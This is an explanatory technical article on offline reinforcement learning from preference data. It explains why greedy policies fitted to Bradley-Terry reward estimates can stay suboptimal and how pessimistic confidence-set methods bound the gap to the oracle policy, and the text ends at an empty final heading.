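# Pessimistic and oracle policies in offline reinforcement learning from preference data: when the gap between them vanishes

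## Preference data, learned rewards and the oracle policy

In offline reinforcement learning from preference data, a system learns how to behave from a fixed set of comparisons, each recording which of two outcomes a person preferred. The system cannot collect new comparisons and is never given a score for any single outcome. The best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers use people's judgments of a language model's answers to train it.

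A learner with a record of people's comparisons can only estimate what people want. To choose a pessimistic policy, the learner uses this estimate but marks down any behaviour for which the record contains little evidence. An oracle policy is the best policy available to a learner that already knows what people want. The theory concerns whether the pessimistic policy becomes as good as the oracle policy as comparisons accumulate, under what conditions, and how fast.

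Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the rater preferred that answer. The dataset records the prompt, the two answers and one bit indicating which answer the rater preferred. It does not record how much better the preferred answer was, or whether the rater preferred it for the fact, the caveat or the length.

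### Policies, rewards and the dataset

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats the prompt as a state $s$ and the response as an action $a$. A policy $\pi$ assigns each prompt a response or a probability distribution over responses, so a language model is a policy. The true reward $r^\star(s,a)$, which nobody observes, is a number that measures how well response $a$ answers prompt $s$ by the raters' standards.

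In the simplest version, called a contextual bandit, the response to one prompt has no effect on which prompt comes next. When a task takes several steps, as with a robot or a long dialogue, raters can compare two whole trajectories, and the sum of the rewards along each trajectory replaces $r^\star(s,a)$.

The dataset contains $n$ comparisons. For comparison $i$, a prompt $s_i$ comes from a fixed distribution $\rho$, and two responses $a_i^0$ and $a_i^1$ come from some sampling distribution, usually one or more existing models. The rater's choice $y_i$ is 1 if the rater prefers $a_i^1$ and 0 otherwise. "Offline" means that all the comparisons are collected before learning starts. In online RLHF, the learner keeps collecting comparisons of responses from its current policy.

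Rankings of more than two responses can be converted into pairs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 language model, raters ranked several responses at once, and the developers split each ranking of $K$ responses into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so a ranking of four gives six pairs. Zhu and colleagues proved that an estimate from the split pairs converges. An estimate from the full rankings has a smaller variance in large samples, though.

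### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn a reward from choices, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference in true reward:

$$P(\text{rater prefers } a^1 \text{ to } a^0 \mid s) = \sigma\big(r^\star(s,a^1) - r^\star(s,a^0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

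The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If two responses have equal reward, raters are equally likely to choose either. They choose the better response about 73% of the time when the reward difference is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Because each difference corresponds to a specific probability, the model also fixes the unit of reward.

Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929 to measure "playing strengths", and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Under the model, the responses to each prompt have a single consistent ordering, which rules out circular preferences.

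The randomness in the model is useful to the learner. If raters always picked the better response, comparisons would show only the order of the responses, not how much better one is than another. Because raters choose less consistently when two responses are close, the frequency of their choices indicates the size of the difference.

But comparisons can identify only differences in reward. Suppose two answers to a prompt have rewards 2 and 1. Rewards of 102 and 101 would produce the same choices, so no amount of comparison data could distinguish the two cases. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the unknown shift may even vary from prompt to prompt. The shift doesn't change which answer is best, because it adds the same amount to every answer to a given prompt. A policy's absolute value, however, has no meaning until someone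 fixes a baseline. Zhu and colleagues remove one such ambiguity by requiring the coordinates of their reward parameter to sum to zero.

Some reward differences may also be impossible to estimate. If raters have compared A with B and C with D, and nothing links the two pairs, the data doesn't determine the difference between A and C. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes this problem for language models, where almost every prompt-response pair in a dataset is unique. Estimating a separate reward for each item would then be hopeless. Describing the items by features they share allows information from one comparison to be used in another.

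### Fitting a reward, then choosing a policy

The standard method has two stages. The learner first fits a reward function to the comparisons, and then looks for a policy that scores well under it. (Some methods, direct preference optimization among them, fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.)

For the first stage, most of the theory assumes a linear reward:

$$r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a).$$

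Here $\phi(s,a)$ is a known vector of $d$ features that describes the prompt and response, and $\theta$ is a vector of $d$ unknown weights, with true value $\theta^\star$. In a language model, the features usually come from the network's internal representation of the text just before the output layer. Liu and colleagues list the vector sizes as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, and 12,288 for GPT-3.

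Write $x_i = \phi(s_i,a_i^1) - \phi(s_i,a_i^0)$ for the difference between the two feature vectors in comparison $i$. The log-likelihood of the dataset under the Bradley-Terry model is

$$L_n(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\, y_i \log \sigma(\theta^\top x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top x_i)\big) \Big],$$

and the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) $\hat\theta$ is the weight vector that makes this sum as large as possible. Statisticians will recognise logistic regression, with feature differences as the inputs and the rater's choices as the outcomes.

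Suppose there are only two responses, each with its own free reward. If raters chose the first in 73 of 100 comparisons, the fitted difference in reward is $\log(73/27)$, or about 0.99, very near the difference of 1 that would produce such a split on average. With only one comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as the difference grows, so no finite difference maximizes it. Zhu and colleagues keep the estimate finite by capping the length of $\theta$ at a constant $B$, but a single comparison can still push a fitted reward as far as the cap allows.

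For the second stage, let

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho,\; a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[r^\star(s,a)\big]$$

be the true expected reward of a policy. Three policies matter in what follows.

- The oracle policy $\pi^\star$ maximises the true reward, so that $\pi^\star(s) = \arg\max_a r^\star(s,a)$.
- The greedy policy maximises the estimated reward $r_{\hat\theta}$ as if it were exact.
- The pessimistic policy has the best worst-case value over a confidence set, meaning a set of reward functions that fit the data well enough to contain the true one with high probability.

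An example with invented numbers shows how they differ. Suppose a prompt has three candidate answers, A, B and C, with rewards measured against a common baseline answer, and raters have seen C only once or twice.

| Answer | True reward | Fitted reward | Lowest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 2.5 | −1.0 |

The oracle policy picks A. The greedy policy picks C, whose fitted reward is high by chance. The pessimistic policy compares the entries in the last column and also picks A, but it won't always match the oracle. If A had been the rarely seen answer, its lowest plausible reward might have dropped below 1.2, and the pessimistic policy would have picked B.

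### The gap

The measure of success is the gap, which most papers call suboptimality:

$$\text{gap}(\hat\pi) = J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[r^\star(s,\pi^\star(s)) - r^\star(s,\hat\pi(s))\big].$$

The second form applies to policies that pick one response per prompt. In the table, the greedy policy has a gap of 1.8 and the pessimistic policy has a gap of 0. Choosing B would have given a gap of 0.5. The gap is never negative, because no policy beats the oracle policy on true reward. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves the gap unchanged, because the constant cancels in the subtraction, so the gap has a definite value even though the absolute rewards do not.

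The gap can be small even when the learned reward is inaccurate. In the table, the fitted reward of A is off by 0.3, but this adds nothing to the gap because it does not change the choice. The error on C adds a lot to the gap under the greedy policy and nothing under the pessimistic one. Errors matter only insofar as they change what the policy does, which is why, in the theory, a learned reward is judged by the policy it produces.

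The gap is also random, because a different sample of prompts, responses and votes would have produced a different learned policy. Some theorists therefore bound the average gap over possible datasets. Others, including Zhu and colleagues in their main guarantee, prove that the gap stays below a stated amount with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any small $\delta$ the user chooses.

### Other uses of the word "oracle"

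The word "oracle" has several meanings in related papers. A preference oracle is a source of labels. Chen and colleagues use "oracle" for whatever reveals which of two answers is preferred, whether a human labeller or a scoring model. An optimisation oracle is a solver that a theorist assumes to exist. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) explain that an algorithm is "oracle-efficient" if it runs quickly given black-box solvers for certain subproblems. Neither meaning involves knowing the true reward. The oracle policy is only a benchmark, and no algorithm in this literature has access to it.

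### What the large-sample limit means

The gap vanishes if, for any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that it exceeds $\varepsilon$ goes to zero as the number of comparisons $n$ goes to infinity. This definition must also specify where the additional comparisons come from. In the basic case, only $n$ changes, while the prompt distribution, the rule for sampling pairs of responses, the true reward and the feature map stay fixed.

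A dataset can also grow without adding evidence about every action or item. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) allows the data collector to choose actions arbitrarily, even adversarially, provided the outcomes come from the real environment. A million records may then concern a single action, so the size of the dataset guarantees very little about the others. Fang and colleagues review a regime in which the number of items grows with the number of comparisons. If each new batch of comparisons introduces new items, the evidence per item may not increase.

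A limiting result can also leave out how much data is needed to get close to the limit. Jiang and Xie give an example from offline learning with observed rewards: estimating a policy's value by reweighting logged sequences of $H$ decisions. Their bound on the number of sequences needed grows like $C^H$, where $C$ bounds how many times more likely the policy is to take any action than the data-collecting policy was. With $C = 2$ and $H = 20$, that factor is about a million. A purely asymptotic statement treats it as a constant and omits it. Most of the results here are therefore finite-sample bounds, which hold at a given $n$ and show how the gap depends on the number of features, trajectory length and data quality. The limit follows by letting $n$ grow with everything else fixed.

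### Where the theory came from

Pessimism came to this subject from offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards, where each record includes a numerical score for the action taken. Optimism helps an online learner because it tries the actions it overrates and learns how good they are, which an offline learner cannot do. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the remedy as an inversion, in which the algorithm subtracts a penalty for uncertainty where an online algorithm would add a bonus.

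By 2020, many conservative algorithms already had good experimental results, but most of the existing theory assumed datasets that covered everything any policy might do, which is rarely true of real datasets. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) sort these algorithms into three families in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. Some keep the learned policy close to the one that produced the data, some lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions, and some build a pessimistic model of the environment.

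Jin and colleagues closed much of that distance in 2020 by proving that if a learner subtracts a valid measure of uncertainty, its gap depends only on how well the data covers the optimal policy's behaviour. They call this an "oracle property", using "oracle" in another sense. In 2021, Rashidinejad and colleagues published an analysis covering the range from datasets of expert behaviour to broad exploratory datasets.

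Banghua Zhu and Jiantao Jiao, who both worked on that analysis, extended pessimism to preference data in 2023 with Michael Jordan. When rewards are observed and there are no features to share information between actions, the uncertainty about an action depends on how often it appears in the data. With comparisons, it depends on what the action was compared with. A response may appear thousands of times and still have an unknown standing relative to another response if no comparisons connect the two, directly or through other responses. Zhu and colleagues proved that a pessimistic policy's gap still shrinks to zero when the comparisons cover the oracle policy well enough, and they constructed a case in which the greedy policy's expected gap does not shrink to zero.

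## Why the greedy policy can stay wrong however much data arrives

The greedy policy picks the option with the highest estimate. An option can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and the estimates alone aren't enough to tell which. The highest estimate therefore tends to be too high, even when the errors across all options average out to zero. More data fixes this only if it reduces the error on every option that could be picked, which a larger dataset doesn't necessarily do.

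### Choosing the highest estimate

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and recommends the one with the highest estimate. It shows that the recommended alternative should be expected to fall short of its estimate even if every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest case, three alternatives each have a true value of zero, and the errors in their estimates are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. With 30 such alternatives, the average excess is about 2.

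In auctions the effect is called the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8 in which the winning bid averaged $10.01. It also cites evidence that bidders in groups of three or four made some profit, while those in groups of six or seven made a loss. A larger group produces more estimates, so the highest one tends to be further above the true value.

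Disappointment is different from the gap, though. With three equally good alternatives, the analyst overestimates the winner by 0.85 but loses nothing by choosing it. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes this distinction for randomised experiments. It argues that picking the treatment with the highest estimated mean should work well for someone who only wants to choose a good treatment, because the whole dataset is used to find the best one. The winner's estimated mean will still be too high.

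Both problems fade when every option gets more data. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If neighbouring values are two standard deviations apart, the best option has the highest estimate 92% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.21. At three standard deviations, the figures are 98% and 0.07. Four times as many observations of each option would halve the noise, which has the same effect on the choice as doubling the spacing.

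The greedy policy can go wrong when some options have far less data than others. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so an option observed 4 times has ten times the standard error of one observed 400 times. Extreme estimates then come mostly from the rarely observed options. *Decision System Engineering* reports that six of Pennsylvania's 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3% of schools. If size made no difference, we would expect one or two. Small samples also produce unusually low scores, but a rule that selects only the highest scores never picks those.

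*Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) shows that always picking the highest observed value can be unboundedly worse than the best available rule, even when the noise is unbiased. The learner there knows how noisy each observation is, but picking the highest value doesn't use this knowledge.

Rashidinejad and colleagues constructed an extreme case for offline learning with observed rewards. The best action makes up over 90% of the data. The other records are spread over so many inferior actions that each almost always appears once or not at all. A single observation of an inferior action has an even chance of exceeding the best action's reward. With 500 records, 20 or more very probably involve inferior actions, so at least one inferior action almost certainly looks better than the best one. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, this construction can make the expected gap of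 the greedy choice as large as any value below 0.3.

### A good fit and a good choice

Maximum likelihood estimation weights every comparison equally, so if a pair of responses accounts for one comparison in a thousand, an error on that pair has a weight of one thousandth in the fit. But if the error makes one of those responses look best, the greedy policy gives that response every time their prompt comes up.

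Jiang and Xie express this as a condition on greedy methods that learn from observed rewards. A small error on the data implies a small gap if the data covers what both the optimal policy and the learned policy would do. The second requirement is awkward because the learned policy depends on the random errors in the data, so nobody can know in advance what it will be. The usual workaround is to assume that the data covers every policy the learner might choose.

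Testing the model on fresh data of the same kind does not solve the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment can beat a random one. The standard method fits a model of employment, finds the assignment that scores best under it, and uses a model to predict the benefit. In the simulation it reported gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range reported in published studies of the real problem. The paper also proves that such false gains can be arbitrarily large even when the model is accurate on held-out data, stable and well calibrated, and when separate samples are used for choosing and evaluating the policy. A model with small errors on the historical assignments can have large errors on the assignments that the optimiser selects. These results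 concern the promised benefit and not the gap, but they show that accuracy on past data is weak evidence of accuracy on the actions a policy will choose.

### An example with four actions

Zhu and colleagues constructed a small preference-learning problem in which the greedy policy does not improve even as the fit does. It has one prompt and four possible actions, each described by three features. The true weights are $\theta^\star = (-1,\ 0.1,\ 0.9)$. The last two columns of the table give the rewards fitted to a large dataset, which depend on the outcome of a single comparison.

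| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if $a_2$ beats $a_3$ | Fitted reward if $a_3$ beats $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.36 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.46 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The oracle policy picks $a_4$, the best action. The dataset contains $n-1$ comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ and one of $a_2$ with $a_3$, but none involving $a_4$.

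Because $a_1$ and $a_2$ differ only in the second feature, the $n-1$ comparisons between them reveal the second weight, $\theta_2$. The same feature separates $a_4$ from $a_3$, so these comparisons also show how much better $a_4$ is than $a_3$, although nobody compared the two. The first feature separates $a_1$ and $a_2$ from $a_3$ and $a_4$, and all the evidence about its weight, $\theta_1$, comes from the single comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$.

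The true reward of $a_2$ is 1 lower than that of $a_3$, so under the Bradley-Terry model $a_2$ wins that comparison with probability $\sigma(-1) \approx 0.27$. Suppose it does win, and let $k$ be the number of times $a_1$ beat $a_2$. The log-likelihood is

$$L_n(\theta) = k\log\sigma(\theta_2) + (n-1-k)\log\sigma(-\theta_2) + \log\sigma(\theta_1).$$

Only the last term contains $\theta_1$, and it keeps rising as $\theta_1$ grows, so the estimate runs to the cap on the length of the weight vector, which is 2 here. When $n$ is large, the first two terms hold $\theta_2$ near its true value of 0.1. Since the weights must sum to zero, the third weight is then $-\theta_1 - 0.1$. At the edge of the allowed region,

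$$\theta_1^2 + 0.1^2 + (\theta_1 + 0.1)^2 = 4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta_1 \approx 1.36.$$

The true value is −1. The greedy policy now picks $a_1$, which has a fitted reward of 1.46 but a true reward of −0.9. The policy's gap is 1.0.

If $a_3$ wins instead, the estimate of $\theta_1$ lands on the opposite edge, at about −1.46. This is also wrong, but it has the right sign, so the greedy policy picks $a_4$ and has no gap. The expected gap for large $n$ is therefore about $0.27 \times 1.0 = 0.27$. It is slightly higher for smaller datasets, because raters prefer $a_1$ to $a_2$ only 52.5% of the time and the estimate of $\theta_2$ can have the wrong sign, which adds another 0.1 to the gap. At $n = 500$ the expected gap is about 0.28.

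Changing the limit on the weights would not help. A looser limit would make the estimate of $\theta_1$ larger and a tighter one would make it smaller, but $a_1$ has a higher fitted reward than $a_4$ whenever that estimate is positive. Shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards a central value, would not help either. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian version of it to guard against disappointment, but here, pulling the estimate of $\theta_1$ part of the way to zero would leave it positive and the choice unchanged.

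Avoiding actions that appear rarely would not help either, because the greedy policy's choice, $a_1$, appears in every comparison but one. The data lacks evidence connecting $a_1$ and $a_2$ to the other two actions.

### The theorem and the simulation

Zhu and colleagues used this example to prove that, for some four-action problem, the greedy policy's expected gap is at least 0.1 for every $n > 1$. Their proof multiplies three lower bounds. The probability that $a_2$ wins the single comparison is above 0.26. The probability that the votes between $a_1$ and $a_2$ are even enough to keep the estimate of $\theta_2$ below 0.5 is at least 0.5. If both happen, the loss is at least 1. The product is 0.13. The bound for even votes assumes $n > 500$, so the written proof doesn't cover the smaller datasets included in the theorem. The failure can still occur with only two comparisons, one of each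 kind, because the greedy policy then chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$ if $a_2$ beats $a_3$.

They also simulated the example with $n$ ranging from 10 to 500, with 100 runs at each size. The estimation error fell as $n$ grew, but the greedy policy's gap did not shrink towards zero. The pessimistic policy used the same estimate, and its gap did shrink towards zero. The simulation checks the calculation on a problem designed to produce the failure, so it does not show how often real datasets have this structure.

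The estimate can converge while the policy stays wrong because of how the error is measured. Zhu and colleagues use a data-weighted norm, which is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward difference over the comparisons in the dataset. In this example, its square is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat\theta-\theta^\star)^\top x_i\big)^2 = \frac{n-1}{n}\,(\hat\theta_2-\theta_2^\star)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\,(\hat\theta_1-\theta_1^\star)^2.$$

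The first term shrinks because the estimate of $\theta_2$ improves, but the second shrinks only because it is divided by $n$. If $a_2$ won its comparison, the error in $\theta_1$ stays at about 2.36 for all large $n$. On its own, that error contributes 0.24 to the norm when $n = 100$ and 0.024 when $n = 10{,}000$, while the ordinary distance between the estimated and true weights stays at about 3.3.

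A test on new comparisons would have the same weakness if it kept the proportions of the original data. At $n = 10{,}000$, only one test comparison in 10,000 would involve $a_2$ and $a_3$. The fitted reward would predict the rest almost as well as the true reward does, so the test results would show almost no sign that the policy would choose an action worse than two of the alternatives.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) cites the theorem as a reason to prefer a pessimistic policy, and plots the estimation error beside the gaps of the greedy and pessimistic policies. Zhu and colleagues connect the greedy policy's failure to overoptimisation in language models, where the true reward starts to fall as training against a learned reward continues.

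### The rare comparison is made only once

The example depends on the dataset containing exactly one comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$, however large $n$ is. That pair's share of the data falls as $1/n$, so the larger datasets are not larger samples from one fixed distribution. If the pair made up a constant share of the data, evidence about $\theta_1$ would accumulate and the greedy policy would eventually choose correctly.

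The example of Rashidinejad and colleagues is similar. It has $N^3$ actions, where $N$ is the number of records, so a larger dataset comes with a different problem that has many more actions. Neither result shows a greedy policy staying wrong forever as data arrives from a fixed source about a fixed set of actions.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee that the greedy gap will be small once $n$ is large, even when the data covers the oracle policy well. For any dataset size, there is a problem in which the decisive comparison is so rare that the data contains it only once. This also matters when the sampling rule is fixed. If a pair accounts for one comparison in a million, a dataset of a million comparisons will contain it about once, and the greedy policy may then depend on a single vote. If that vote is misleading, correcting the policy would take several million more comparisons.

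## How pessimism works and why it bounds the gap

A pessimistic learner starts from the same maximum likelihood estimate as a greedy one, so a misleading vote distorts the estimate equally for both. But the pessimistic learner scores each policy by its lowest plausible value, so a policy whose estimated value depends on a single vote gets a low score, even if that vote favoured the policy.

### Lower confidence bounds

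The argument is shortest when the learner observes rewards directly and has to pick one action. Jiang and Xie assume that the learner can compute an interval for each action's mean reward $R(a)$, and that every interval contains the true mean. The lower end of the interval, $R^-(a)$, is the lower confidence bound. The learner picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest one. If $a^\star$ is the best action, then

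$$R(a^\star) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^\star) - R^-(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^\star) - R^-(a^\star).$$

The left inequality holds because the true mean of $\hat a$ is at least its lower bound. The right one holds because no action has a higher lower bound than $\hat a$. The gap is therefore at most the amount by which the lower bound underestimates the best action's true mean. This limit does not depend on how wide the other actions' intervals are.

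In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the best answer, A, had a true reward of 2.0 and a lowest plausible reward of 1.4, so the gap could not exceed 0.6, however uncertain C's reward was. If A's lowest plausible reward had been 0.9, the learner would have picked B, and the bound on the gap would have risen to 1.1. Jiang and Xie note that any other action can replace $a^\star$ in the argument. B has a true reward of 1.5 and a lowest plausible reward of 1.2, so the learner's choice is at most 0.3 worse than B. Since A is 0.5 better than B, the choice is at most 0.8 worse than A.

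### The algorithm for linear rewards

Comparisons constrain only differences in reward, so the learner cannot compute a separate interval for each response. Zhu and colleagues instead construct one set of plausible weight vectors and derive all the lower bounds from it. Their algorithm, pessimistic MLE, has five steps.

1. Fit the weights $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of the feature differences, $\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$.
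3. Form the confidence set $\Theta_n$ of all weight vectors $\theta$ with $\|\theta - \hat\theta\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \le R_n$ that also satisfy the cap on length and the sum-to-zero condition. Here $\|u\|_M$ means $\sqrt{u^\top M u}$.
4. For each policy $\pi$, compute the worst-case value $\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\theta \in \Theta_n} \theta^\top m_\pi$, where $m_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[\phi(s,\pi(s))] - v$.
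5. Return the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $\hat J(\pi)$.

The vector $m_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus a fixed reference vector $v$. The small number $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible when the comparisons never test some combination of features.

With $\lambda = 0$, the distance in step 3 is the data-weighted norm, under which the greedy policy's estimate looked accurate in the four-action example. The confidence set therefore contains every weight vector that nearly agrees with $\hat\theta$ about the pairs in the dataset, though these vectors may disagree strongly about other pairs. The set is an ellipsoid that is longer in directions that fewer comparisons test.

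### How large the confidence set must be

The guarantee needs a radius $R_n$ large enough for the set to contain the true weights $\theta^\star$. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2},$$

where $C$ is a universal constant, $d$ is the number of features and $B$ is the cap on the length of the weight vector. The algorithm uses the right-hand side as $R_n$.

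The proof combines two facts about the average negative log-likelihood $\ell$. Write $\Delta = \hat\theta - \theta^\star$ and take $\lambda = 0$. Since $\hat\theta$ minimises $\ell$, its loss is no higher than that of the true weights. Since $\ell$ curves upwards, its value at $\hat\theta$ is at least $\ell(\theta^\star) + \nabla\ell(\theta^\star)^\top\Delta + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2$. Together these give

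$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2 \;\le\; -\nabla\ell(\theta^\star)^\top\Delta \;\le\; \|\nabla\ell(\theta^\star)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_\Sigma .$$

The gradient at the true weights is an average of $n$ feature differences, each multiplied by an independent voting error with mean zero. Its size is therefore of order $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$. Dividing both sides by $\gamma\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ gives the bound.

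The factor $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the reward differences that the model allows. If differences can reach 2, $1/\gamma$ is about 9.5, and if they can reach 5, it is about 150, because the exact size of such large differences is hard to estimate from votes. If feature vectors have length at most $L$, differences can reach $2LB$, which is the bound used in the proof, although the statement of the lemma has $LB$.

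### Estimated value minus radius times width

For linear rewards, step 4 needs no search. Any $\theta$ in the ellipsoid can be written as $\hat\theta + u$ with $\|u\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \le R_n$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $u^\top m_\pi$ cannot fall below $-R_n\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}m_\pi\|_2$, and some $u$ on the boundary reaches that value. So

$$\hat J(\pi) = \underbrace{\hat\theta^\top m_\pi}_{\text{estimated value}} \;-\; \underbrace{R_n}_{\text{radius}} \cdot \underbrace{\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\, m_\pi\big\|_2}_{\text{width } w(\pi)} .$$

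This calculation ignores the cap and the sum-to-zero condition, which can exclude the worst point of the ellipsoid. When they do, the formula gives a value below the exact minimum, but that value is still a valid lower bound.

The greedy policy maximises the estimated value. The radius is the same for every policy and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The width differs between policies and measures how little information the comparisons give about a policy's average features. Suppose a policy differs from the reference by one unit of a single feature, and a share $p$ of the comparisons vary that feature by one unit while the rest leave it unchanged. With $\lambda = 0$ the width is $1/\sqrt{p}$, so the penalty is proportional to $1/\sqrt{np}$. The penalty therefore depends on the number of comparisons that vary the feature, $np$, rather than on the size of the dataset.

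Because the width depends on average features, uncertainties about different prompts can cancel. For example, a policy might answer one of two equally common prompts 100 words longer than the reference and the other 100 words shorter. If reward is linear in length, a mistaken weight on length would not change the policy's average value, so length adds nothing to the penalty. Jiang and Xie also describe pointwise pessimism, which subtracts a separate penalty from each response. It is simpler to compute but would penalise this policy for length on both prompts.

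### The proof in three terms

Let $J_v(\pi) = \theta^{\star\top} m_\pi$ be the true value of a policy measured from the reference. It differs from $J(\pi)$ by the same constant for every policy, so the constant cancels in the gap. Adding and subtracting the worst-case values gives

$$\text{gap}(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J_v(\pi^\star) - \hat J(\pi^\star)}_{\text{underestimation of the oracle policy}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\pi^\star) - \hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{difference in scores}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi) - J_v(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overestimation of the chosen policy}} .$$

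The difference in scores is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest score. The overestimation term is never positive if the true weights lie in the confidence set, since the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at one of its members. Only the underestimation of the oracle policy can add to the gap. From the closed form, it equals

$$(\theta^\star - \hat\theta)^\top m_{\pi^\star} + R_n\, w(\pi^\star) \;\le\; 2R_n\, w(\pi^\star).$$

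One $R_n w(\pi^\star)$ comes from the error in the estimate and the other from the penalty that the learner subtracted.

This is the main guarantee of Zhu and colleagues, their Theorem 3.2. For any $\lambda > 0$ and any reference vector $v$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{gap}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\Big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[\phi(s,\pi^\star(s)) - v\big]\Big\|_2 .$$

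The proof gives $2C$ where the theorem has $C$, but this doesn't change the rate. The suggested $\lambda$ is proportional to $1/n$, so both terms under the square root shrink together. The gap then falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, provided the oracle policy's width stays bounded as the dataset grows, which depends on coverage. The theorem also holds if any other policy replaces $\pi^\star$ on both sides.

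### Only uncertainty about the oracle policy counts

The same three terms apply to the greedy policy, with the estimated value $\hat\theta^\top m_\pi$ in place of the worst-case value. The difference in scores is still never positive, but the greedy policy may now be overestimated by as much as $R_n$ times its width. The two guarantees are

$$\text{gap}(\text{greedy}) \le R_n\big[w(\pi^\star) + w(\pi_{\text{greedy}})\big], \qquad \text{gap}(\text{pessimistic}) \le 2R_n\, w(\pi^\star).$$

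In the bound on the gap, pessimism replaces the greedy policy's width with a second copy of the oracle policy's width. The pessimistic bound is therefore much smaller than the greedy bound when the greedy policy is much more uncertain than the oracle policy. If all policies had the same width, the two bounds would be equal.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a version of this asymmetry for any decision. Let a learner maximise an estimate $\hat f$ of a true objective $f$, and let $x^\star$ be the best option. The learner's loss is at most

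$$\inf_x\Big( [f(x^\star) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat f(x)] \Big) + \sup_x\big(\hat f(x) - f(x)\big).$$

The infimum is small if at least one good option is not badly underestimated, but the supremum is small only if no option is badly overestimated, which is much harder to ensure when there are many options.

Buckman and colleagues also analyse partial pessimism, for learning from observed rewards. Their algorithm multiplies the penalty by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the bound, the uncertainty about a good policy has weight $1+\alpha$, and the largest uncertainty about any policy has weight $1-\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0, which gives the greedy method, to 1 removes the largest-uncertainty term and doubles the weight on the uncertainty about the good policy. They argue that the best setting generally lies between these two values.

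Jin and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to what they call spurious correlation, meaning that the greedy policy depends on the same data as the errors in its estimated value. The oracle policy is fixed before data collection, so the errors in its estimated value can average out over possible datasets. Pessimism removes the contribution of spurious correlation to the bound, leaving uncertainty about the optimal policy, which they prove no algorithm can eliminate.

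### The four actions again

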